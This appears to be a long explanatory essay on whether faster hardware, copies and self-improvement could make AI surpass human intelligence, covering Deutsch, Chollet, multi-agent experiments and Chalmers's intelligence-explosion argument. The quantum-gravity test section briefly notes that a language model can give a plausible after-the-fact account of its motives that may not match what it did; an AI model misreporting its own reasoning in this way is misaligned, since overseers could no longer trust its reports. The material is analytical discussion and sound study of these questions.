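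Pinker also argues that speed helps little in a search that grows exponentially. Suppose someone looks for a correct theory by trying every possible one, and each extra bit in a theory's description doubles the number of candidates. A search that reached theories of 100 bits would, if run a thousand times faster, reach only about 110 bits in the same time, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Scientists make progress by looking in the right small part of the space, an ability Pinker attributes to the quality of their thinking.

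Aaronson replies that this objection changes the example, which speeds up a simulated Einstein who already has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts. This is a good answer to the claim that speed is nearly useless. Einstein found general relativity in about ten years, however large the space of possible theories, so a fast enough Einstein would find it in days.

It is harder to say what the fast Einstein would do next. The real Einstein spent much of his last thirty years looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, and failed. At a thousand times the speed, he would have reached the same failure in eleven days. A faster mind has its good ideas sooner, but then it runs out of them sooner too. Pinker also points to Einstein's limits, remarking that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein" and giving quantum physics and world government as examples.

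### Deutsch's argument

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, denies that any mind could be to people as people are to dogs. He believes that people are universal explainers, beings that can understand anything that can be understood if they have enough time and memory. He argued for this in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and defended it against the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, an interview from January 2022. The argument has four premises:

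1. Brains are universal computers.
2. As far as hardware is concerned, minds can therefore differ only in speed and memory.
3. People can add both speed and memory to themselves.
4. The ability to create explanations is all or nothing, and people have it.

Deutsch concludes that no machine can think anything that people cannot in principle think. This claim is about which ideas a mind could ever reach, and it leaves open how long the mind would take to reach them.

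### Brains as universal computers

Anyone with a pencil and enough paper and patience can follow the rules of a Turing machine, so people are universal computers in at least that sense. A few scientists, including the physicist Roger Penrose, think brains also do something no computer can do. If they are right, the comparison between minds and computers does not hold.

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson uses the theory of computation to argue that there is no higher level to reach. A finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed amount of memory, is much weaker than a Turing machine. For example, it cannot check whether the brackets match in every possible text, because deeply nested brackets will eventually exceed its memory. Aaronson points out that there is no comparable step up from a Turing machine, because past a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, and they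 differ only in speed.

Critics object that brains have limited memory and people die, while a Turing machine has an endless tape. In *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a forum discussion of passages from the book, one critic concludes that there was no jump to universality because there is no jump to infinity. A defender answers that people can make more memory whenever they need it. The objection would also rule out laptops, which we call universal even though their memory is finite.

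A more damaging objection to Deutsch's claim is that some tasks would take absurdly long. Deutsch told Patel that his claim excludes tasks that need more speed or memory than a mind has. He gave the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. Some versions of it would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve.

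With 30 cities there are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ routes. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ routes a second would need 140,000 years to check them all, and one a thousand times as fast would need 140 years. Adding two cities multiplies the number of routes by 930, which cancels nearly all of the thousandfold speedup.

A better method helps far more than faster hardware. In 1962 Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a method that stores the best route through each group of cities, so that the computer works out each one only once. For 30 cities this takes about 30² × 2³⁰ steps, or roughly 10¹². At 10¹⁸ steps a second, the computer would finish in about a millionth of a second, if it had room for some 32 billion stored results. It would have to be more than 10¹⁸ times as fast to check every route in the same time.

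A universal computer can run either method, so we cannot infer from a mind's universality whether it will solve the problem in a microsecond or in 140,000 years. For most practical purposes, a mind that would need 140,000 years to solve a problem is unable to solve it.

Aaronson grants that a human who thought ten thousand times as fast as the rest of us would be impressive, but says we could still follow that mind's history by playing it in slow motion. Following one day of its thought would take us 27 years. People who fell behind at that rate could not take part in its decisions, even if they could understand every one of its thoughts.

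### What extra hardware can supply

The astronomer Martin Rees has speculated that aspects of reality are beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if Rees means speed or memory, computers can supply what we lack, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means anything else, Deutsch thinks the claim amounts to saying that the world is not explicable.

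Rees's defenders might say that minds need specialised hardware. Perhaps one part of the brain produces love or mathematical insight, and no amount of ordinary memory can replace it. Deutsch answers that any such part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device could calculate which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust, and a person born without the part could then feel love.

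This reply shows that a person with the device would have the missing ability. But the device adds a new program as well as more speed and memory, and the ability comes mainly from the program. If someone gave a dog a device that calculated all the signals of a human brain, there would be a human mind in the dog's head, but it would be odd to conclude that dogs could always understand quantum theory.

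A critic in the forum discussion makes a similar point about Einstein, who said that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. Strictly speaking, any understanding that depends on the pencil belongs to Einstein and the pencil together. Paper helped Einstein because he could remember the important results and reason further with them. If a calculation is too long for anyone to do this, a person can carry out every step and still not understand the result.

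Mathematicians already know of examples of this. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked well over a thousand cases. People can verify any one case and trust the whole proof, but nobody can hold all the cases in mind at once and see why the theorem is true.

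Deutsch distinguishes calculating from understanding. If universal computation were enough for understanding, every laptop would already be a universal explainer. He therefore needs his separate premise about explanation, and facts about Turing machines cannot establish that premise.

### Adding hardware to people

According to Deutsch, if a technology can make a computer think faster than a brain, it can also make a brain think faster. Patel doubts that people can increase their speed and memory so easily. A technician can plug more memory into a computer but not into a brain. A phone already gives its owner an enormous external memory, but the owner can read only about four words of it a second.

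One critic of Deutsch accepts that people could come to understand anything if new hardware merged with their brains slowly and seamlessly enough, but argues that the future self could not explain those ideas to the present one. Similarly, a physicist cannot explain to a kindergartner what group theory, a branch of algebra, implies about semiconductors. The child might learn to manipulate the symbols correctly but would have no idea why anyone would want to. On this view, the beings that understand everything may be our successors rather than us.

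*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues that Deutsch confuses what minds could do in theory with how well they perform. General-purpose computers are all universal but not equally capable. Deutsch can answer that people could always upgrade themselves, but he would be conceding that they will perform worse until they do.

Access to the upgrades might also be very unequal. Deutsch told Patel that a shortage of hardware is "easily fixable by adding more hardware", and his premise would be true even if only one person in a million could afford the upgrades, or if they came late. If machines think a thousand times as fast as people, and connecting brains to the same hardware takes ten years longer, the machines will have done the equivalent of 10,000 years of human thinking by then. Neither problem affects Deutsch's conclusion about range, but both affect whether people could keep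 up.

### The ability to explain

The argument depends mostly on the last premise, because two universal computers can run programs of very different quality. Deutsch holds that explanation is a single general ability. A person who has it can notice a problem, guess at a solution, and criticise and test the guess. He believes people acquired this ability in one "jump to universality", along with other attributes such as consciousness.

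He compares it to the way we write numbers. A notation that needs a new symbol for each larger size of number is limited by its largest symbol. A small change in the rules, using ten digits whose values depend on their position, removes that limit and lets us write any whole number.

The comparison also shows how the premise could fail. Ten digits are enough to write every whole number, but no finite string of them gives the square root of two exactly, so the notation is universal for whole numbers but not for all numbers. People might likewise be able to reach every explanation of one kind but not those of other kinds.

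Deutsch considers such limits arbitrary. He says that to claim something is impossible, we need to explain why. Mathematicians have such an explanation for undecidable propositions, which a given set of axioms can neither prove nor disprove, but Rees has none for his inconceivable truths. Deutsch compares believing in a realm that only superhumans can explain to believing in the Greek gods.

By the same standard, however, Deutsch needs to explain how people came to be universal. He admits in the book that we have little explanation of creativity or consciousness. He also says that levels between AI and a universal explainer are conceivable, and only "tentatively" assumes that there are none. His critics point out that if there were an idea no human could have, no human would notice that it was missing. Rees's claim and its denial are both speculative.

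Animals are evidence that the ability may come in degrees. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle without having seen another cat do it. The cat seems to form a theory and test it, so he suggested it has a limited kind of creativity. Deutsch replied that genes can contain programs sophisticated enough to handle situations no ancestor met. A wolf chasing a rabbit has never seen that exact pattern of trees, but another wolf would do much the same in its place. A dog caught in a bush can only shake itself, because it has no program for making matters temporarily worse to get free. Deutsch thinks even a person telling a scary story by a campfire does something no animal can.

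This reply could explain away almost anything an animal does, since nobody knows exactly what its genes contain. Research on human origins does not settle the matter either. Cantlon (2024) doubts that any one special skill, such as language or social reasoning, could have produced all the others. Cantlon also criticises the alternative, that many abilities evolved separately, because it can explain any ability after the fact but predicts none. Deutsch's single jump avoids part of this criticism because it concerns a general ability, but we still can't explain what changed in the brain.

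### Differences between people

Patel had published a written rebuttal, *Contra David Deutsch on AI*, two weeks before the interview appeared. In it, he argues that the universal explainers hypothesis cannot account for clever animals and unintelligent people. In the podcast *Episode 54*, the presenters call his alternative the "Hardware+Scaling hypothesis" and credit him with admitting that it has problems too.

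In the interview, Patel cited a survey in which 21 to 24% of American adults had the lowest level of literacy and could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up the figures on a bank deposit slip. If everyone is a universal explainer, he asked, could these people have invented an algorithm for quantum computers?

Deutsch answered that they could, if they acquired the necessary knowledge and habits of thought. He accepted that some people have damaged brains, but said that when a problem affects 24% of the population, the cause must be software. He gave the example of Brett Hall, an admirer of his work who would like to speak Mandarin. Deutsch said that nothing in Hall's brain prevents him from learning it, but that he will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to flee to a foreign country and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to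 speak.

A difficulty can be common without coming from software. Short sight is at least as common, and it comes from the shape of the eye. The comparison with languages is stronger, since a person's circumstances clearly affect what they learn. But children at the same school, who have the same reasons to learn arithmetic, still learn it at very different speeds.

Patel then cited identical twins who grew up in different families. He put the correlation between their IQ scores at 0.8, about as high as when one person takes the test twice. Deutsch replied that researchers cannot control for everything. He suggested that IQ might depend on how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that adults might unknowingly respond to some trait that identical twins share. He added that unrelated things are correlated all the time.

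This is possible, but it is a poor explanation by Deutsch's own standards, because nobody has identified the trait or explained how it works. It also fits badly with the link between brain size and test scores among siblings. Deutsch can still accept a role for genes, because he allows that some of a person's software may be genetic, though he thinks people can change it.

None of this evidence refutes the claim about range. Suppose one student needs five years to understand quantum computing and another would need fifty. Both can understand it in principle, yet their IQ scores would differ enormously. To refute Deutsch, Patel would need to find someone with a healthy brain who could never learn the subject, however much time and help they had, and no study runs long enough to identify such a person.

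The evidence is a much bigger problem for a stronger claim that some of Deutsch's admirers make. According to *Episode 53*, Hall argues that universality makes all people equally intelligent, in the sense of having an equal capacity to learn. That does not follow, because two computers can both be universal while one has a thousand times the memory of the other.

### Scaling and the quantum-gravity test

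Deutsch does not expect larger versions of today's systems to become universal explainers. He wrote in *The Beginning of Infinity* that a chatbot could get much better at imitating people without coming any closer to thinking. Later, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he and Siskin wrote that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and even that an AI program is the opposite of an AGI. He believes people will eventually build an AGI, but only after they understand how people create explanations.

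Deutsch told Patel that an AGI could have had the idea for the smartphone when most people thought it would fail, but that no mere AI could. If a trading program makes a fortune, he credits the person who thought of a new way to search for trades. Patel objected that AlphaZero started from an almost blank network and found good moves by itself. Deutsch agreed that this was possible in chess, but said it was not possible in the economy, where most value comes from new knowledge.

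More recently, David Deutsch accepted a test that could prove him wrong. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, and could explain why it had chosen this problem and how it had solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch agreed this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He puts most weight on the model's explanation of why it chose the problem, because he thinks human thinking consists mainly of choosing what to care about.

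Solving quantum gravity is far too hard to be a necessary test of general intelligence. No human has done it, so a machine that fails has done no worse than any human. The test would also be difficult to mark. Physicists might be unable to check a new theory if its distinctive effects appeared only at energies far beyond the reach of any accelerator. And a language model can produce a plausible account of its motives after the fact, so examiners would need records of what it did.

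An OpenAI system has written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, but they bear on only part of the test. If their main results hold up, they show that a machine can find proofs that are new to mathematicians, which makes it harder to argue that AI only rearranges what people have already written. They do not show that the system chose its problems for reasons of its own, which is what Deutsch cares about most. They also do not show that it can explain a physical observation, because pure mathematics does not require that.

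Some manuscripts also deserve more trust than others. Checking a proof by computer in Lean rules out errors of logic, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly defined a prime as any odd number, Lean would accept a trivial proof, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number. If a manuscript has no formal proof, mathematicians must also check its reasoning, which can take far longer than the machine took to write it.

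If GPT-8 passed the test and was a much larger model of the same design as today's, Deutsch would have been wrong about scaling, but he would have been right if it relied on a new discovery about creativity.

### The same range with different performance

Two chess players can have the same moves available to them and still differ greatly in skill. A beginner can legally play every move that the best engine can, but still loses every time. Similarly, if people and machines could understand all the same ideas, the machines might still have nearly all the new ones first.

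Deutsch's argument therefore does not counter the fast Einstein scenario, and he does not claim that it does. Aaronson's case requires a program as capable as a person and only the weak version of the scaling thesis, since faster hardware clearly lets that program do more thinking in each calendar year. For work that involves no waiting, a form of the proportional version also holds, because a program running a thousand times as fast produces the same results in a thousandth of the time. That particular mind's output rises in proportion to its speed, but this does not mean that it has become a thousand times as intelligent.

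More computing power can produce the minds Rees and Vinge describe only if the threshold version is true above the human level. Vinge's strong superhumanity would have to include thoughts that humans could not reach in any amount of time. Nobody has given an example of such a thought, and perhaps nobody could. Deutsch's position requires that there is no such threshold above the human level. He does believe in one threshold, the jump to universal explanation, but he thinks a machine will cross it by running the right program, and that more chips can't make up for a wrong one.

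People who expect scaling alone to produce a general intelligence disagree directly with Deutsch about whether today's training methods can find the right program with enough computing power. The theory of universal computation cannot settle this, because it guarantees only that a computer could run such a program once a person or a training process had found it.

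## Copies, organisation and human methods of thinking

People usually make discoveries with the help of methods such as writing results down, dividing work among specialists, criticising one another and running experiments. According to the popular form of the scaling thesis, a machine that has these methods will gain from extra hardware as a civilisation gains from extra people. A data centre could then become what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence, even if no mind in it were cleverer than a person.

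### The advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over brains:

- Input and output speed: today's language models can take in several books in seconds.
- Processing speed: more compute can speed up one line of reasoning or let a machine follow many at once.
- Memory: models have already memorised large parts of the internet and are probably nowhere near the technological limit.
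- Substrate independence: a mind can move to a more powerful or more efficient computer, perhaps while it is running.
- Lossless replication: engineers can copy a mind together with its memories, keep a backup, and start or stop copies as they need them.
- Shared experience: copies can exchange full records of what they have seen and done, and identical copies can also exchange what they have learned from it.

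Copying is simple because a trained model is a file of parameters plus whatever notes or conversation it is working from. Copying both produces a second instance with the same knowledge as the first. Each person needs about 25 years to become a research scientist, but a developer pays to train a model once and then pays only to run each copy.

Identical copies of a model can share what they learn. When a model learns from an example, the training software calculates a gradient, a list of small changes to the parameters that would reduce the model's error. If a thousand copies each work on a different task, the software can average their gradients and apply the result to every copy. The copies stay identical, and each has learned a little from all thousand tasks. A surgeon can describe an operation to colleagues but cannot transfer the skill in this way.

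This works only if the copies have the same parameters, and the benefit grows more slowly than the number of copies. Averaging mainly reduces random noise, which falls with the square root of the number of independent examples, so a hundred times as many copies make the average only about ten times as precise.

Records of someone else's decisions can also mislead a learner. Genewein and colleagues warn that such records may lack the causal information the learner needs. A hospital's files might show which patients received a drug, but not what the doctor noticed before prescribing it.

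Slow communication may even have benefits. Neil Lawrence, whose argument Genewein and colleagues discuss, thinks people form deep, compact models of the world because they can exchange so little information at a time. Machines that can send one another everything may never need such models. Training on human writing seems to give machines at least some of our abstractions, but it is unclear whether this is enough.

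### Chollet's argument from culture

Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficient learning, argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that a better brain would add little by itself. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* quotes the essay at length and answers it point by point. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is known for its warnings about superintelligence.)

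Chollet thinks human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. Children who grow up in the wild do not develop normal human abilities. A gifted person 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. People with exceptional IQs today do not solve the great outstanding problems or take over the world, which Chollet thinks they would do if the brain were the main constraint. He therefore expects a superhuman brain in a human body to achieve about as much as a clever person does now. It could achieve much more only if its surroundings improved too, just as a factory needs more than a faster conveyor belt to raise its output.

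MIRI replies that chimpanzees also depend on their environment, yet humans far outdo them, so this dependence doesn't prevent large differences in ability. The reply is effective against Chollet's most general claims. But culture may account for much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, an objection that also applies to Yudkowsky's argument from evolution.

Exceptional people are weak evidence about what exceptional machines could do. MIRI points out that Einstein's brain was not a hundred times as large as other people's or ten thousand times as fast. We can therefore learn little from his life about what such a brain could do.

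The strongest example in the reply is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind. People had built up knowledge of Go over many centuries, and no player could have rediscovered it all alone. DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, started with records of human games. AlphaGo Zero started with none, and after three days of playing against itself it was far better than any person. For this one skill, a machine's own practice had replaced centuries of shared human learning. Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because a computer can play millions of games quickly and the winner is always clear, whereas it could not test millions of cancer drugs in three days.

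Chollet's argument may even imply that machines have an advantage. If most human ability lies in culture, a mind that can absorb the culture should gain most of the ability, and machines can already read much of our culture because it is written down. A language model starts with a library that the gifted person in Chollet's example, who lived 10,000 years ago, did not have.

Some of our culture is harder for a machine to acquire. Laboratory skills often pass from person to person without anyone writing them down, and a machine that has read every paper in chemistry still needs a laboratory. To become superintelligent, it must also go beyond what people already know. Chollet's argument therefore gives us good reason to doubt that better hardware is enough, but it doesn't do much to show that machines would stay at the human level once they have our knowledge and tools.

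### Why a million copies are not a million researchers

In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum with guidance from four chess masters. MIRI concludes that people combine their thinking inefficiently because speech is slow, so a machine might be able to beat a thousand people with less than a thousand times the processing power of one brain. The game also suggests that many copies of a weaker system may not match one stronger system, since thousands of weaker players together lost to one stronger player.

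Copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60% of the time.

Most cases lie somewhere in between. If *n* copies each estimate a quantity, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

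*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of just 0.1, a million copies are worth ten independent estimators. A developer could lower the correlation by training the copies differently, but they would then have different parameters and could no longer learn by averaging their gradients. Similar minds are also more likely to duplicate one another's work, a problem that economists include in their models of research.

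Discussion between copies does not necessarily help. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves that agents who all have the same evidence cannot create new information about the answer by talking, because everything they say comes from that evidence or from chance. The proof assumes an ideal reader of the evidence, so real models may still benefit if the discussion makes them think for longer.

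Talking can be essential when agents have different evidence. Suppose three agents each see a different tossed coin and must say whether the total number of heads is odd. Any two who pool what they know can still do no better than guessing, but all three together can answer with certainty.

Communication also takes much more computing power as a group grows. If every agent reads every other agent's latest message, five agents read 20 messages in a round and a thousand agents read 999,000. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, if questions and answers are equally long, a two-round debate among five agents takes as much computing power as 20 separate answers, and one among a thousand agents takes as much as about 500,000. Organisations avoid this by appointing managers. But if each manager supervises ten people, a million workers need six layers of management, and details get lost in the summaries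 at every layer.

Some steps have to happen in order, however many copies are available. A mathematician may need to finish one part of a proof before starting the next, and a chemist may need the result of one experiment to design another. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, described the consequence in 1967. His law has the same form as the formula for a fast thinker who has to wait for data, with serial steps in place of waiting. If a fraction *s* of a project is serial and *n* workers can divide the rest perfectly, the project becomes faster by a factor of

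1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *n*).

Take a project that would keep one worker busy for 100 weeks, five of them on serial steps:

| Copies | Time needed | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 weeks | 1× |
| 20 | 9.75 weeks | 10.3× |
| 100 | 5.95 weeks | 16.8× |
| 1,000 | 5.1 weeks | 19.6× |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 weeks | 20.0× |

A million copies would finish the divisible 95 weeks of work in about a minute, but the project would still take five weeks. No number of copies can make it more than 20 times as fast.

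Faster copies can get past this limit where more copies cannot, but only if the serial steps consist of thinking rather than waiting.

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed project and a fixed way of working. A million copies can work on a million separate projects, so their total output may grow much more than the speed of any one project. Engineers can also redesign work so that less of it is serial. Transformers replaced LSTMs partly because an LSTM has to read its training text one token at a time, while a transformer can process many tokens at once.

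MIRI's own guesses about AI research depend on this kind of redesign. In the reply, MIRI suggests that researchers who thought a thousand times as fast might make progress 50 times as fast, and that computers a thousand times as fast might speed up today's researchers by at most five times. If researchers kept working in the same way, the first gain would require thinking to take up about 98% of a project's time and the second would require computing to take up about 80%, which cannot both be true of the same project. But MIRI assumes that faster researchers would switch to smaller, quicker experiments, so thinking and computing can partly substitute for each other.

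### Sutton's bitter lesson

People need not design every detail of how copies cooperate, because a machine might learn better ways of working than the ones we give it. The history of AI gives some support for this. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have been the most effective by a large margin.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, attributes this to the falling cost of computation. During a single project, researchers have a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so building in human knowledge is a good way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, computing power becomes much cheaper, and methods that can use more of it, such as search and learning, overtake those built on human knowledge. This happened in chess and Go. *The bitter lesson of AI research* quotes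 Sutton's conclusion that the contents of minds are too complex to build in, so researchers should build in only methods that can discover them.

This advice conflicts with the popular claim if giving machines human methods of thinking means programming those methods in by hand, which Sutton expects to do worse than general methods in the long run. But a language model can learn to draft, check and revise from human writing, so it acquires human methods through a general learning method.

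The bitter lesson does not show that compute is sufficient, since people had to invent the general methods and blind search failed even in chess. It also does not show that gains are proportional to compute, since a method can outperform all others and still need ten times as much computing power for each small improvement. Many of the best examples of the lesson come from tasks with plentiful data or a clear score, which much of science lacks.

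### One agent against many

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. Developers often combine several agents and give them human roles such as planner, critic and judge. These teams often beat a single agent, but they use much more computing power, so a fair comparison gives the single agent a similar amount.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites a study by Choi and colleagues that tested several models on several benchmarks. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A simple majority vote over the five agents' answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so the agents would have done better to vote without debating.

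A team's advantage over a single attempt often disappears when one model is given repeated attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single attempt and one model had also been tested with repeated attempts. In 53 of them, the repeated attempts did as well as the team or better.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with five kinds of team, giving each the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. The questions required several facts in sequence, such as where the director of a particular film went to school. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent scored 39.0% on average and the best kind of team 38.0%. With 100 tokens, teams did better than the single agent, but Tran and Kiela think this is too few for useful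 reasoning.

The budgets were hard to match with Google's Gemini models because a single call often produced much less visible reasoning than its budget allowed, while a team produced more by making several calls. This may explain why two kinds of team scored 66% on one test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the single agent scored 60%.

Single agents should also do well in theory. An agent's message to a teammate comes from the material the agent has read, so it cannot contain more information about the answer than that material. An ideal reasoner would therefore prefer the full material to the message. Real models lose track of details in long or confusing texts, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up in those cases because they can divide or filter the text.

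Teams have done much better on some practical tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. Single agents and teams were given the same total number of steps. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. Its members could research regulations, company filings and other matters at the same time, while a single agent had to research them one by one.

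On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and the worst team scored 17.0% compared with the single agent's 56.8%. To craft a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. The agents in the worst-scoring team also never communicated, and the team's final step joined their answers without comparing them, so its low score partly reflects the lack of any checks.

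Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. This is only a rough rule. On a set of office tasks, a single agent scored 62.9%, but a team whose members debated one another scored 66.4%.

A simple model from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests why better agents may gain less from discussion. Suppose that in each round, 30% of the agents who are wrong switch to the right answer, and 10% of those who are right switch to a wrong one. A group that starts 60% right improves to 66%, but one that starts 90% right falls to 84%, because far more of its agents are right and could switch to a wrong answer. With more rounds, both groups approach 75%.

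Giving agents different evidence does not guarantee a useful discussion either. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave agents separate pieces of the evidence, their debates did better than a baseline that used less computation, but worse than random guessing among the four possible answers and worse than a control in which the messages did not match the question. The experiment used only one model, so a better one might combine the evidence successfully.

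Together, these experiments are evidence against a general rule that output grows in proportion to the number of agents. They do not set a limit on what teams can achieve, because people designed most of the teams and tested them on short tasks. A developer who trained agents to cooperate for months, as Sutton's argument might recommend, could get very different results.

### Agents with a research question

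Research takes much longer than these tests and makes more use of human methods. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the main questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent could not look up the answers. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a model for analysing tables is receiving data unlike its training data. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments.

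The agents had most of the methods that human researchers use. They could delegate work to other agents, keep a log and ask AI reviewers for criticism. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves. This surprised the researchers' colleagues. Nine of the eleven had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas much like the authors' own, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers found many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of rethinking the work.

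More computing power would probably not have saved these papers, because both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. They had access to criticism and experiments but lacked the judgement to use them well. For the scaling thesis to apply to research, a larger model or more training would have to supply that judgement.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew they were reviewing an AI's work on a question they had answered themselves. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result does not seem to depend on one model or one set of tools, though it could change with later models. It is also weak evidence about research with a clear score to improve, where agents have already beaten human experts in some tests.

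### Two scores for one model

A change in the software around a model sometimes makes a larger difference than most changes in hardware. This software, called a harness, connects the model to a task and determines what the model remembers between steps. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

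With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. The other harness preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long records so that it could reuse earlier work. Astra scored higher with this second harness and cost less to run, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, in the 167 cases Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times as fast with the second.

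OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense its records. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

The model still matters a great deal. TNW reports that, with the same standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% mixes the effect of a better model with that of a better memory.

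The two Astra scores fit Chollet's view that a mind's abilities depend on what surrounds it. They also suggest a quick way to improve machines, because a developer can give every copy the better memory at once. But they make it harder to attribute a machine's performance to its hardware, since the same model did better with less computation. Memory also does not ensure good judgement. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could keep a running log of their research, but they still abandoned their best ideas within hours.

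## The proportionality thesis and self-improving machines

An AI agent that is good enough at AI research can help build a better AI researcher, which can help build an even better one. I. J. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Machines could then far surpass people even without much more hardware, because each generation would make better use of the same chips.

Good began with a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Its successor might be much better or only slightly better, and Good's argument doesn't establish which, so his conclusion that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong.

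### Three premises

Chalmers makes the missing step explicit. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. Each premise also assumes that no war, ban or other obstacle stops the work. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the machines themselves, choose not to build the next generation.

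He gives two arguments that human-level AI is possible. The brain appears to be a machine, which engineers could in principle simulate, and evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. An opponent could answer that the mind depends on something non-physical, or that evolution was extraordinarily lucky.

The step from AI to AI+ relies on extendible methods such as machine learning, which people can keep improving after AI reaches the human level. Anyone who denies this step would have to claim that human intelligence is at or near a peak, or that it happens to be the highest level people can build, and neither seems likely.

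The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, and each machine can build another 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the latest machine is about 107 times as intelligent as the people who built the first one.

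The thesis needs to hold for only one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Whether it holds depends on how intelligence is measured, and Chalmers accepts that it would probably fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

The argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single thing. If better programmers can write programs that program even better than they do, programming ability alone could explode. Other abilities would follow only if they improve along with programming, which is more plausible for science than for wisdom.

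### Gains that get smaller

Chalmers describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might lead to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total is

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

Every machine can build a better one, as Good said, but there is no intelligence explosion because no generation is more than about 21% more intelligent than the people who started the process.

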